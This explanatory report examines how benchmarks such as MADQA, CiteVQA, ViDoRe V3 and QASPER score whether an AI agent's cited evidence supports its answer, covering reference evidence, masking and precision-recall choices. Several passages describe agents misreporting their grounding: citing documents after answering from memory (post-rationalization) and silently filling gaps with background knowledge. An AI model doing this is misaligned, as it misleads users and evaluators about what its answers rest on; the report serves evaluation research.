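# Scoring whether an AI agent's cited evidence supports its answer

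## What it means for evidence to back an agent's answer

An AI agent that answers questions is a language model that works in steps, using tools such as a search engine or a browser, before it answers. It usually returns its answer with citations to the passages, pages, image regions or stretches of video that it offers as evidence. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare such systems, have mostly scored only the answer. Some now score the evidence as well, because an agent can give the right answer and cite a passage that does not support it.

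Suppose a town called Alder publishes a report on building permits every year. Someone asks an agent with access to the town's files how many permits Alder issued in 2018 and 2019 in total. Page 12 of the 2018 report lists 310 permits and page 9 of the 2019 report lists 340, so the answer is 650, and neither page is enough to support it alone. Real benchmarks contain questions like this. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) introduces MADQA, a set of 2,250 human-written questions over 800 PDFs. One question concerns excess permit revenue in Minnesota from 2014 to 2019. The 2018 report has figures only through 2018, so the agent also has to find the 2019 report and add up the figures. About 17% of MADQA's questions need more than one page, and in roughly half of those the pages are in different documents.

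### From question to citation

Between the question and the answer the agent runs a loop: it makes a search or runs some code, reads the result, and picks its next step in light of everything so far. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, write the loop down for agents that analyse scientific data:

$$\tau = (u_1, o_1, \dots, u_n, o_n), \qquad a = \pi_\theta(x, \tau)$$

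Here $x$ is the question, $u_i$ is the agent's action at step $i$, $o_i$ is the observation it returned, and $\tau$ is the trajectory, the record of the whole run. The agent $\pi_\theta$ turns the question and the trajectory into an answer $a$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which hold what it learned in training. On the Alder question, the trajectory might contain a search for the 2018 report, the text of page 12, another search and the text of page 9. The documents can affect the answer only through these observations. But the agent can also draw on what it learned in training, and we can't tell from a correct answer alone which source it used.

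An agent can add citations while it writes an answer or afterward. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared models that write the answer and its citations in one pass with models that draft the answer first and then add or check citations. Across four datasets, it found a consistent trade-off between how much of the answer the citations cover and how often they are correct. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for its Claude models, returns an answer in blocks, each of which can pair a claim with the passages that support it. The company's Research agent instead has a lead agent, several search subagents and a separate subagent for citations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*. In a design like that, the agent that chooses a citation may not be the one that wrote the claim.

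### Four outcomes

If a benchmark scores the answer and the evidence separately, every question ends in one of four ways.

| | Cites the right pages | Cites the wrong pages |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 650, citing page 12 (2018) and page 9 (2019) | 650, citing page 4 (2019), which describes a school hall with 650 seats |
| Wrong answer | 640, citing page 12 (2018) and page 9 (2019), after a slip in the addition | 1,900, citing the permit report of the surrounding county |

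Only the top left cell holds a grounded answer, meaning one whose claims the cited or observed evidence supports. A benchmark that checks answers alone merges the two cells in each row, and the loss is larger than it may sound. *Loyal Agents* (2026) sorts 100 replies from a small model, Marin-8B-Instruct, which had to choose an action and cite numbered items of evidence for it. In 70 replies the action was right and the reasoning traceable to the evidence, and in 8 the action was right but the grounding weak. Another 19 had the wrong action with reasoning that stayed faithful to the evidence. An answer-only score would pass 78 of the 100 and write off those 19 along with the replies that misused the evidence, although the remedy is quite different. (The required output format made the model fill in citation fields, so the sample is a poor guide to how often an agent would cite well unprompted.)

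The MADQA paper breaks wrong answers down further. Of 3,273 errors by search agents, 28.8% were like the 640 in the table, where the agent had the right page but misread it. In 35.7% the agent had the wrong document, and in 23.0% it had the right document but the wrong page. The rest were refusals.

The county figure in the bottom right cell illustrates a failure that *Lazy Grounding* (2026) isolates, in which the agent takes accurate evidence about a related question and gives that question's answer instead. The county report is accurate, but it isn't about Alder. Prompting the agent to check the constraints in the question made this failure less frequent but did not eliminate it.

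### How a right answer comes with the wrong evidence

Answer-only scoring hides the cases in the top right cell most completely, and they are not rare. *DataTrace* (2026) tests agents on finding the root cause of faults in data. Depending on the model, between 14.8% and 23.1% of correct diagnoses lacked sufficient evidence. The models' accuracy ranged from 19.5% to 68.8%, and the problem persisted in the more accurate ones.

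The most obvious way for an agent to reach the right answer without supporting evidence is from memory. Perhaps a local newspaper printed Alder's two-year total and the article was in the model's training data. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate websites, targets cases where the agent appears to finish the task but has filled gaps in what the site showed with background knowledge, without saying so. MADQA tested how often models could answer correctly from memory or luck by giving six leading models its questions without the documents. They got between 9.1% and 15.2% right, with an average of 11.2%. MADQA attributes about 3 points of that average to chance on yes/no and other two-way questions and about 8 to facts recalled from training.

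Multiple choice makes blind guessing easier, and it also lets an agent reach the answer by eliminating the other options. Suppose the Alder question came with four options: 180, 290, 325 and 650. An agent that has found only the 2019 report, with its 340 permits, can rule out the three smaller totals, answer 650 and cite page 9. The inference is good given the options, but a reader who had only page 9 could not work out 650 from it. In a starker case, Zhang and Li asked an agent which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a dataset from which they had deleted that gene. The agent noted that the gene, PECAM1, was missing, but still gave it as "the only option left". The benchmark scored the answer fully correct. On the 18 questions in this part of their study, Claude agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without any. Roughly one in five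 correct runs fitted the pattern of elimination, and a similar share fitted recall.

An agent can sometimes reach the correct answer without enough evidence to support it. In one *DataTrace* comparison, 75 of the 326 correct diagnoses of faults that produced an explicit failure fell short of the evidence threshold, while all 105 correct diagnoses of faults that let the data drift silently met it. The agent can probably infer the cause of an explicit failure from the symptom and skip the tracing, though the experiments establish this only for the settings tested.

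An agent may also answer from what it already knows and then look for a document to cite. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalization. In its example, a model that already knows the capital of Germany cites a sentence about Berlin's nightlife because it contains the word "Berlin". Post-rationalization can also produce a citation that supports the answer. If the model had cited a document that names Berlin as the capital, nobody could find fault with the citation by looking at it.

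### Match, support and reliance

That last possibility shows why "right evidence" is too loose a phrase. It can refer to any of these:

- Does the cited evidence match the reference evidence, the pages that the benchmark's makers marked as the right ones?
- Does it support the claim, so that a reader who had only that evidence could conclude that the claim is true?
- Did the agent rely on it in reaching the answer?

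These are three separate questions, though people often treat them as one. They get the same verdict on an easy case, but on the Alder question any one of them can get a different verdict from the other two.

| What the agent did | Match | Support | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found both figures in a five-year table in the 2020 report, answered 650 and cited the table | no | yes | yes |
| Read page 12 and page 9, added wrongly, answered 640 and cited both pages | yes | no | yes |
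| Recalled 650 from training, then looked up page 12 and page 9 and cited them | yes | yes | no |

The five-year table is good evidence that nobody marked. A score based on matching, which counts how many cited pages belong to the reference evidence and how many of the reference pages the agent cited, gives it no credit because the annotation is incomplete. The claim with the bad addition gets a perfect page score, but anyone who checks it against the pages will reject it.

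The recalled 650 is the hard case because the output is identical to that of an agent that did the work. Wallat and colleagues therefore include reliance in their definition of a faithful citation: the model must have retrieved the document, and the document must support the statement and have had a causal effect on it. Testing the causal condition takes an experiment, such as changing the document and running the agent again, because the answer alone doesn't show whether the condition is met. Causal influence without support is not enough either. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of how researchers trace the evidence behind agents' outputs, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it, and that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing.

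If match and support are both fine, reliance probably matters little to someone who only wants to know how many permits Alder issued, because the two pages establish the number, however the agent got there. It matters a good deal to someone deciding whether to use the agent on next year's reports, which no newspaper has covered and which are in no model's training data.

The literature uses "faithfulness" inconsistently. Wallat and colleagues complain that some researchers use it for what this report calls support. MADQA flags a correct answer as unfaithful when its cited pages overlap little with the reference pages. That is a reasonable proxy on a benchmark whose questions are meant to be answerable only from the documents, but it would wrongly flag the agent that used the five-year table and miss the one that answered from memory.

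### Support as a definition

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an early formal definition of support. It calls a statement $s$ "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies with it a set $P$ of parts of some body of documents, and a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to $P$, $s$", reading $s$ as of a given time.

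A statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply the test. In the running example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, learns that it came out in November 1968, and asks how old Harrison was at the time. The answer "He was 25 years old" can't be tested until context fills in its meaning, which is roughly that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" was released. An encyclopedia paragraph that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports that statement without giving his age at the release, because the definition allows some reasoning over the evidence, including arithmetic.

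$P$ is a set, so it can include both of the pages that the Alder question needs. "According to page 12 and page 9, Alder issued 650 permits in 2018 and 2019 together" passes, but it fails if either page is removed, so checking each page in isolation would wrongly find no support. Rashkin and colleagues give a similar example, in which three films' running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes support a total of 558. They list it among the difficult cases because the hearer must also know that those three films make up the trilogy and assume that every figure refers to the theatrical edition. The generic hearer is an idealization, and in the 2023 journal version, Rashkin and colleagues note that actual verdicts come from a pool of raters who differ in background knowledge and in how strictly they apply the test.

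### Support is not truth

Suppose page 9 contains a misprint, and Alder issued 304 permits in 2019, not 340. The agent's answer of 650 is then false, but it still passes the test because it is correct according to the two pages. Rashkin and colleagues explicitly accept this consequence. They avoid judging whether statements are factual, treat the source as a given, and leave its quality to other measures. Wallat and colleagues likewise note that a wrong answer can have a correct citation if the document it came from is wrong.

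A benchmark may not catch the error either. If its makers took the answer key from the same documents, as in MADQA, the key would also contain 650, and the agent would get full marks for both answer and evidence. An answer can also be correct but unsupported. The agent that cites the school hall has given the true total, assuming no misprint, but its evidence doesn't support that total. When a claim is supported, the reader knows where to look and that the source backs the claim, but must still judge whether to trust the source, in this case Alder's report.

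### Why the reader needs the location

Readers have to find the supporting evidence before they can use it. Naming the document may be enough for the half of MADQA's documents that have five pages or fewer, but the longest has 859 pages. Agents also find the right document more easily than the right page. One Claude-based agent scored 89.5 out of 100 for citing the right documents and 51.1 for citing the right pages.

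Products differ in how precisely they locate the evidence for an answer. Google's search grounding links a span of the answer to a web page's URL, so the reader has to search the page for the relevant sentence. Anthropic's citation feature returns the cited text and, for a PDF, the page range. It cannot cite images or scans without extractable text.

Precise citations can save a checker time. *Where Did That Come From?* reports that pointing annotators to individual source sentences cut their time by 30% on long documents. Its definition of attribution deliberately includes incorrect claims, so that a checker can trace a mistake to the sentence it started from. A reader given the answer 640 with citations to pages 9 and 12 can redo the sum in a few seconds. A citation that names only the document can also hide an error. "Alder permit report, 2019" looks like a sensible source for a permit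 total, even if the agent picked the page about the school hall.

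## How benchmarks decide which evidence is the right evidence

Many evidence scores compare an agent's citations with reference evidence, so a mistake in the reference evidence becomes a mistake in every agent's score. A benchmark's makers can mark a page as evidence when it does not support the answer, or they can mark one good page and overlook another. An overlooked page is harder to catch because the page they did mark supports the answer.

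### Sufficient, necessary and minimal

A set of pages is sufficient for an answer if it supports the answer by itself. It is minimal if it is sufficient but would not be without any one of its pages. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* defines MADQA's reference evidence in this way, with $\mathcal{E}$ for the set of pages and $a$ for the answer:

$$\text{ENTAILS}(\mathcal{E}, a) \quad \text{and no proper subset } \mathcal{E}' \subset \mathcal{E} \text{ suffices to derive } a$$

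A page is necessary if every sufficient set contains it, so whether a page is necessary depends on what else is in the collection. A page that is necessary when the town's files hold two reports may stop being necessary when someone adds a third.

A question can have several minimal sets of evidence, and they can differ in size. On the Alder question, page 12 of the 2018 report and page 9 of the 2019 report form one minimal set, and the five-year table in the 2020 report forms another by itself. These sets have no page in common, so no single page is necessary. The number of minimal sets can also grow quickly. If the 2018 figure appears on three pages and the 2019 figure on two others, there are 3 × 2 = 6 minimal pairs, and the five-year table makes seven sets. An annotator can correctly record just one of the seven, but the scoring is wrong if it treats that set as the only right answer.

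### Marking pages by hand

MADQA relies on professional annotators, who spent over 1,200 hours writing the questions and marking the evidence. Its makers collected the PDFs from DocumentCloud, a public document repository, and looked for clusters of up to 30 related documents so that questions could span several of them. Each question had to be unanswerable without the documents but could not reveal where the answer was, which ruled out "What is the email on page 4?". For each question, the annotator listed the file and page number of every page required. If a question asks for the most expensive spaghetti on two menus, the annotator lists both menus, because the lower price is needed to show that the other is higher.

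To choose the annotators, the makers gave 20 candidates the same documents. They then gave GPT-5 each question along with the pages the candidate had marked, and checked by hand any item it got wrong. Only candidates with no errors in the manual review went on to the real work. (The dataset card lists the GPT-5 check as a stage of the whole pipeline, while the main text describes it only for this trial, so it's unclear whether all 2,250 questions went through it.)

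A check like this tests whether the marked pages are sufficient, but it can't show that they are minimal, since a model that answers correctly from three pages might have needed only two. Human results are stronger evidence of sufficiency, as people answered 99.4% of the 500 test questions correctly when given the right pages. But neither test checks for other pages that would have worked as well. Under the guidelines, annotators record only the first or most plausible occurrence when the same evidence appears more than once, which keeps the work manageable. However, figures tend to recur across a series of annual reports, so the clusters that make multi-document questions possible probably also give many questions more than one minimal set of pages.

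### Finding crucial evidence by masking

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, automate the whole process, because they consider marking by hand too expensive and too inconsistent. Their benchmark has 1,897 questions on 711 PDFs, and its unit of evidence is the element: a whole paragraph, table, figure or note. The construction goes roughly like this:

1. A parser splits each page into elements and records the coordinates of a box around each one.
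2. An agent searches the elements, across pages and sometimes across documents, and gathers related ones into an evidence package.
3. A model writes a question and answer from the package, following templates that the makers distilled from real questions.
4. A model tries to answer from the package without the original document. If it fails, the question goes.
5. A model tries to answer with no document at all. If it succeeds, the question goes.
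6. A model tries again with one element masked, meaning hidden, and repeats this for each element in turn. If it fails without an element, that element is "crucial", and the rest are "supplemental". If no element is crucial, the question goes.

The average package has 2.57 elements, of which about 1.6 are crucial.

Step 4 is easier to pass than it sounds, because the model also receives screenshots of the full pages and the chain of reasoning linking the elements to the answer. The model's success therefore doesn't quite show that a reader with only the elements could reach the answer.

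Step 6 is the interesting one, and it helps to work out what it would find with an ideal model, one that answers correctly exactly when the visible elements are sufficient. Call the package $P$ and write $\mathcal{M}(P)$ for the collection of minimal sets inside it. Then:

$$e \text{ is crucial} \iff P \setminus \{e\} \text{ is not sufficient} \iff e \text{ belongs to every } M \in \mathcal{M}(P)$$

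Masking finds the elements that all the minimal sets in the package share. When two elements contain the same fact, the minimal sets may share very little. For example, the Alder package might hold the two permit tables and also a sentence from the 2018 report's summary that repeats the figure of 310.

| Hidden element | What the model can still read | Its answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table on page 12 (310 in 2018) | 310 in the summary, 340 on page 9 | 650 | supplemental |
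| Summary sentence (310 in 2018) | 310 on page 12, 340 on page 9 | 650 | supplemental |
| Table on page 9 (340 in 2019) | 310, twice | wrong | crucial |

Only the page 9 table counts as crucial, although nobody could work out 650 from it alone. CiteVQA computes recall over crucial elements only, so an agent that cited just this table would get full recall. If the package repeated the 2019 figure too, no element would be crucial, and CiteVQA would discard the question, as it does whenever all the evidence is duplicated. It keeps questions whose evidence is only partly duplicated, even though their recall target leaves out evidence the answer needs.

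Masking elements in groups would fix this, since a model would fail if both copies of the 310 were hidden. The number of tests would also be manageable, since a package of three elements has seven non-empty subsets and the largest packages, with ten elements, have 1,023.

Real models also depart from the ideal. A model that fails by chance makes a supplemental element look crucial, and one that guesses the hidden figure makes a crucial element look supplemental. A more basic limit is that masking can only compare elements inside the package. If the agent in step 2 never found the five-year table, the tables on pages 12 and 9 will both look indispensable. Ma and colleagues write that the procedure guarantees that every crucial element is necessary, but that holds at most relative to the package.

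Experts with PhD-level training audited 200 questions, rating how well the marked evidence supports the answer, and the evidence scored 4.91 out of 5. This is a good sign for the evidence in the reference set, but it is little help in judging whether the set is missing other evidence.

### Questions that need no document

If a model can answer a question from memory, it needs no evidence. Benchmark makers have dealt with such questions by measuring, deleting or labelling them.

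MADQA measures how often models answer correctly without the documents, which averages 11.2%, and keeps the questions they got right this way. For example, GPT-5 correctly answered that a restaurant called Chicken Annie's Original opened in 1934. Open-answer questions like this one account for 5.1 of the 11.2 percentage points. The rest come from yes/no and other two-way questions, on which the models did better than chance.

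CiteVQA deletes questions that a model can answer without the document, but its test for this in step 5 uses only one model, Qwen3-VL-235B, so questions that other models can answer from memory may remain. Masking probably catches some of these, because if the masking model can answer from memory, it will still succeed whichever element is removed, and the question will have no crucial element.

*ViDoRe V3* (Loison, Macé and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 3,099 questions over 26,000 document pages, labels questions that models can answer without the documents instead of deleting them. It calls a question "easy" if at least one of six models got it right without documents, and 48.6% of the questions met that test. This figure isn't directly comparable with MADQA's 11.2%, which is an average over models. Even when given the right pages as images, Gemini 3 Pro did better on the easy questions,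 answering 79.7% of them and 64.7% of the hard ones, though some of that gap may just be because the easy questions are simpler. One advantage of labelling over deletion is that the benchmark's makers can redo the labels when newer models can answer more questions without the documents.

### Where annotators disagree

People who agree on which fact answers a question may still disagree about how much of the page counts as evidence for it. For ViDoRe V3, annotators drew boxes around the content that supported each answer. Loison and colleagues took the pages that two or three annotators had marked, merged each person's boxes into a single zone, and compared the zones by intersection over union (IoU), the area two zones share divided by the total area they cover. The average IoU was 0.50. The annotators typically agreed on the relevant content but differed in how much of its surroundings to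 include. If one person boxes a single row and another boxes the whole ten-row table, their IoU is about 0.1, even though they have the same evidence in mind.

The paper also reports an average F1 of 0.60 for the same zones. For any single pair of zones, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so if every pair had the average IoU of 0.50, the average F1 would be 0.67. The average can be as low as 0.60 only if the pairs vary a good deal, with some annotators agreeing closely and others hardly at all.

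People can draw consistent boxes when the target has a clear edge. In *MedSPOT* (2026), annotators boxed the buttons and fields that a user of clinical software would need, and their average IoU was 0.874. Evidence on a page often has no clear edge, so CiteVQA takes its boundaries from the parser, and two runs on the same document give nearly identical boxes. Choosing a whole table over the one relevant row is still a convention, though.

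MADQA marks whole pages as evidence and reports high annotator agreement on pages in its pilot study. ViDoRe V3's results are more mixed. Its annotators rated pages as not relevant, critically relevant or fully relevant, and their agreement was 0.469 by Krippendorff's alpha and 0.760 by Gwet's AC2. Both measures correct for chance agreement. Loison and colleagues put more weight on the AC2 figure because a model had already filtered out most of the irrelevant pages, and alpha tends to be low when nearly all items fall in one category. On the French physics slides, though, both measures were low, at 0.213 and 0.334, so this weakness of alpha does not easily explain the disagreement there.

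With text passages, the difficulty shifts from boundaries to what counts as relevant. Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *GaRAGe*, had professional annotators label over 35,000 retrieved passages for 2,366 questions, about 15 per question. The labels break down as follows:

| Label | Share of passages |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | 31.2% |
| Related information | 26.4% |
| Outdated | 7.8% |
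| Unknown | 8.0% |
| Irrelevant | 26.6% |

Evidence can become "outdated" without anyone editing it, and the guidelines let annotators use outdated passages for some questions, depending on how time-sensitive the question is. For 427 questions, the passages contained too little information to support any answer, so the right response was to decline.

In GaRAGe, an annotator wrote a long answer with citations after the passages were labelled. An independent check of 300 answers found that 97% of their 2,340 claims had support in at least one passage. GaRAGe scores a model's citations against the ones the annotator chose. The best model reached an F1 of 58.9%, but models may lose some points for citing a passage that answers the question just as well as the annotator's choice. The passage labels could identify those cases, but this score does not use them.

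### Valid evidence outside the reference set

The same problem affects any matching score, which is why the agent that cited the five-year table got no credit for it. Loison and colleagues acknowledge that complex questions may have valid retrieval paths outside their annotations. The model they used to filter pages could also discard relevant ones before any person saw them. In a test on 103 relevant pages, it kept 98%, but annotators could not recover the rest.

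Researchers usually test a literature-search system by giving it a paper and checking how many of the works in that paper's bibliography it finds, so the bibliography serves as ready-made reference evidence. In *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) had a model judge, GPT-OSS-120B, rate each of 9,204 human citations from 250 computer science papers for topical relevance to the citing paper. The judge also rated equally long lists from several automated rankers.

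The judge rated 51.4% of the human citations moderately relevant or higher, against 86.0% and 87.8% for the two best rankers. In the 250 papers, 5.13% of citations were to the writers' own work or that of a direct collaborator, about 2.5 times the rankers' rate of roughly 2%. Those citations were no less relevant than the others, so favouritism doesn't explain the low average. Many of the off-topic citations have good reasons, such as crediting the Adam optimizer or a software library by citing a paper whose abstract is unrelated to the citing paper's subject.

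I don't think the gap shows that the rankers choose better than people, and neither do Sahu and colleagues, who describe topical relevance as one aspect of citation quality. The judge was given the full text of the citing paper but only the title and abstract of each candidate. The study did not consider the passage around each citation, which may show why the paper cites the work, and nobody checked the judge's ratings against people's. The rankers also worked from the same text as the judge, which presumably helped them.

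The study's more useful result for evidence scoring is that only 16.8% of the best ranker's top 20 results were in the papers' own bibliographies, yet the judge rated 86.0% of its results relevant when the lists were as long as the bibliographies. If the judge is even roughly right, most of the results that precision counts as errors here are relevant work that the authors did not cite. The study concludes that researchers should report recall, topical relevance, diversity and closeness of co-authorship together.

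Bibliographies are an extreme case because authors don't write them as answer keys. MADQA's annotators marked pages specifically for an answer key, so it should contain far fewer off-topic entries. It may still omit valid evidence, because an annotator who has found one sufficient set of pages has little reason to look for another.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to record several reference sets $E_1, \dots, E_m$ and compare the agent's citations $C$ with whichever fits best:

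$$\text{score}(C) = \max_j F_1(C, E_j)$$

ViDoRe V3 scores a model's boxes against each annotator's separately and keeps the highest F1. This covers only the alternatives drawn by at least one of up to three annotators. It also slightly favors models in comparison with people, whose F1 of 0.60 is an average over pairs of annotators rather than a best match.

MADQA later extended the gold standard for fewer than 5% of its questions, mostly by adding optional context. These changes came from a review of questions that no model or human tester had answered correctly. An agent that gets 650 from the five-year table would never trigger that review, because its answer is right. Reviewing correct answers whose citations miss the reference pages would be a better way to find alternative evidence.

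In pooling, a standard practice in search engine research, benchmark makers gather what several systems retrieved for a question and have people label all of it. GaRAGe's labels resemble a pool from a single retrieval pipeline. Pooled labels can be reused, but a new agent may find good evidence that no earlier system retrieved. Thorough annotation also takes a lot of human work. MADQA took a little over half an hour per question, while ViDoRe V3 took nearly four hours for relevance ratings, boxes and written answers, often from more than one person.

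In CiteVQA, an agent's citations pass if they recover at least 60% of the crucial elements or if a model judge gives them at least 4 out of 5 for supporting the answer. Some models get much of their credit through the judge. Kimi-K2.5 recovered 6.2% of crucial elements on average, so it can have reached the 60% threshold on at most about 10% of questions, yet it got full credit on 19.1%. At least 46% of its fully credited answers must therefore have passed on the judge's score alone.

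Some of those answers presumably cited good evidence that the pipeline had overlooked. Others may have cited the right element with a badly drawn box, which fails the overlap test but can still pass a judge. The pass rate doesn't distinguish between these cases. Using a judge also makes the score depend on the judge's mistakes. People could review the citations that only the judge accepted and add the valid ones to the reference evidence, so that later agents could match them without a judge.

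## Precision and recall over cited passages

A benchmark that has reference evidence still needs a rule for comparing an agent's citations with it. The usual rule treats both as sets and counts the overlap. Write $C$ for the set of pages the agent cited and $E$ for the reference evidence. Evidence precision $P$ is the share of the cited pages that belong to the reference evidence, evidence recall $R$ is the share of the reference evidence that the agent cited, and evidence F1 is their harmonic mean:

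$$P = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|C|}, \qquad R = \frac{|C \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,|C \cap E|}{|C| + |E|}$$

Suppose someone asks how much the town of Alder overspent its road budget in 2021. The town's accounts list the budget on page 12 and the actual spending on page 47, so those two pages are the reference evidence. One agent cites four pages and another cites one.

| Cited pages | Precision | Recall | F1 |
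|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 13, 47, 90 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 12 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 0.67 |

The agents have the same F1, though one cited extra pages and the other missed reference pages. F1 equals $2h/(2h+m)$, where $h$ is the number of correctly cited pages and $m$ is the number of errors, counting both wrongly cited pages and missed reference pages. Both agents made one error per correctly cited page, so each has an F1 of 2/3.

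A reader would prefer the over-citing agent. Someone who opens all four of its pages wastes a minute on pages 13 and 90 but can check the answer, while someone who opens only page 12 finds the budget but not the spending, and so can't check it. Benchmark makers who care more about missing evidence can use a weighted version of F1, $F_\beta = (1+\beta^2)PR/(\beta^2P+R)$. With $\beta = 2$, the over-citing agent gets 0.83 and the other gets 0.56. Reporting precision and recall next to F1 also shows the difference.

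F1 at least stops an agent from scoring well by citing everything. An agent that cited all 859 pages of MADQA's longest document for a question with two reference pages would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.002. The plain average of those numbers is 0.50, but F1 is 0.005.

### Empty sets

If an agent cites nothing, its recall is 0 but its precision is 0 divided by 0. A scorer can count that as 0 or leave the question out of the average, and the choice can reverse a ranking. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark of 830 hard search questions over a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents, report the precision and recall of each agent's citations along with a figure called coverage. Coverage appears to be the share of answers with at least one citation, and the averages appear to skip the rest. Otherwise it is hard to explain how Gemini 2.5 Pro could cite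 41.5% of the reference documents on average when its searches had found only 35.3%. If that reading is right, counting the uncited answers as 0 changes which of these two agents has the better precision:

| Agent | Coverage | Precision as reported | Precision with uncited answers as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 78.0% | 91.8% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5 | 98.0% | 83.4% | 81.7% |

In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), models cited least often on yes/no questions, in every dataset and setting, because they tended to reply "yes" or "no" without pointing to a document. An average that skips uncited answers would therefore also underrepresent yes/no questions.

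The reference evidence can also be empty. About 10% of the answers in QASPER, a set of questions about research papers, mark the question as unanswerable from the paper, and such questions have no evidence. A few answerable questions have none either, because the answer is "no" and the only evidence is that the paper never mentions the thing asked about. An agent is right to cite nothing for these questions, so it makes sense to define F1 as 1 when both sets are empty. But an agent that never cites anything also gets full marks on them. Scoring these questions separately would prevent that.

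*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) studies how condensing sources before a model reads them affects its citations. It leaves undefined evidence scores undefined instead of turning them into zeros. That is defensible as long as the number of questions excluded from the average appears next to it.

### Averaging

Suppose an agent answers ten questions. For nine of them it cites one page, which is correct. For the tenth it cites eleven pages, and only one is correct. The average of its ten precision scores is 0.91. If we pool the citations instead, 10 of 20 are correct, so precision is 0.50. The per-question average describes a typical answer, while the pooled figure is the chance that a randomly chosen citation is correct. A few answers with long citation lists can therefore dominate the pooled figure. Mody weights each question equally instead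 of pooling.

The average of per-question F1 scores can differ from the F1 calculated from average precision and recall. An agent that cites four pages on half its questions and one page on the other half, as in the road budget example, has an average precision of 0.75 and an average recall of 0.75. The harmonic mean of those averages is 0.75, but the agent's F1 was 0.67 on every question. A results table can therefore be correct even if its F1 doesn't match the precision and recall listed beside it.

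A benchmark that combines several datasets needs a weight for each one. *LegalBench-RAG* (Pipitone and Houir Alami, 2024), a benchmark for search over legal documents, weights its four source datasets equally. One has 4,042 questions and another has 194, so on the full benchmark a question from the small dataset counts about 21 times as much as one from the large dataset. The paper's experiments avoid this issue by using a reduced version with 194 questions from each dataset. Even there, the average hides large differences between datasets. In one setup, recall averaged 62.2% but ranged from 28.3% on merger agreements to 84.2% on the privacy policies of consumer apps.

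### Several annotators

When several people have marked evidence for the same question, a scorer can compare the system's evidence with each person's and keep the best score, as ViDoRe V3 does with boxes. QASPER, introduced by Dasigi, Lo and colleagues (2021) in *A Dataset of Information-Seeking Questions and Answers Anchored in Research Papers*, used this rule earlier. Its 5,049 questions came from people who had read only a paper's title and abstract. Other people then read the full paper, answered the question and selected the smallest set of paragraphs, figures and tables that contained the answer. If several paragraphs would do equally well, annotators were to prefer the earliest. Evidence F1 is the system's best score against any one annotator's set.

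Suppose one annotator answers the road budget question by marking page 12 for the budget and page 47 for the spending, and another marks pages 30 and 51, where the same two figures appear again. The scorer compares an agent's citations with each annotator's pages separately and keeps the higher F1. An agent that cites pages 30 and 51 gets 1.00, because it matches the second annotator exactly. An agent that cites pages 12 and 30 gets 0.50, because it cites the budget twice and never the spending. If the scorer merged the annotators' pages into one set of four, both agents would get 0.67, because the merged set doesn't record which pages belong together.

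The best match can only improve when someone adds another annotator, so scores depend on how many there are. In QASPER the number ranges from one to six per question, with an average of 1.6, though 98% of the test questions have more than one. Dasigi and colleagues ran into this when they estimated human performance. They took questions with at least three annotations and scored each person's evidence against the other people's, which gave an average F1 of 71.6. They call that a lower bound, partly because each person had one fewer set to match than a model would. (The best model at the time reached 39.4.)

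More annotators also make it more likely that someone has recorded an alternative evidence set, and such sets affect scores. In *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), counting equally good pages as hits raised a keyword search's recall in its top five results from 73.4% to 76.6%.

Mody uses QASPER's evidence F1 to score a program that picks out sentences for a model to read and cite. The score rose from about 0.09 to 0.18 as the program picked fewer sentences. The rise could come from citing fewer irrelevant paragraphs or from finding more of the right ones, and F1 alone doesn't show which.

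### Documents, paragraphs and characters

Precision and recall can be computed over documents, paragraphs, sentences or characters, and the same citation can score very differently depending on the unit. In LegalBench-RAG, the reference evidence is a range of characters in a file. One question is whether the licenses in a software agreement between Cardlytics and Bank of America are nontransferable, and its reference evidence is the 632 characters from 44,579 to 45,211. Suppose those characters sit inside a paragraph that runs from 44,000 to 46,000, and an agent cites the whole paragraph. Counted by paragraphs, precision and recall are both 1. Counted by characters, recall is still 1, but precision is 632/2,000, or about 0.32.

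| What the agent cites | Document F1 | Paragraph F1 | Character precision | Character recall | Character F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole paragraph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Characters 44,500 to 45,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| The next paragraph | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Document scores can't separate the right clause from the paragraph after it, and contracts in this part of the benchmark average about 56,000 characters.

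Character scores can rank an incomplete citation above a complete one. A citation of characters 44,500 to 45,000 omits the last third of the reference passage, which may contain the words that settle the question. It still scores higher than a citation of the whole paragraph, which contains everything the reader needs. Someone checking the answer would probably prefer the whole paragraph. Paragraph scores treat the two citations as equal, which seems closer to right here, but they would also give full credit for citing three irrelevant words in the correct paragraph.

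An agent that cites three sentences from one paragraph has three citations if the scorer counts sentences and one if it counts paragraphs. Mody's compressors work on sentences, while QASPER's annotations mark paragraphs, so Mody's study maps each cited sentence to its paragraph before scoring. It recommends that researchers state which unit they count, because results with different units are not comparable.

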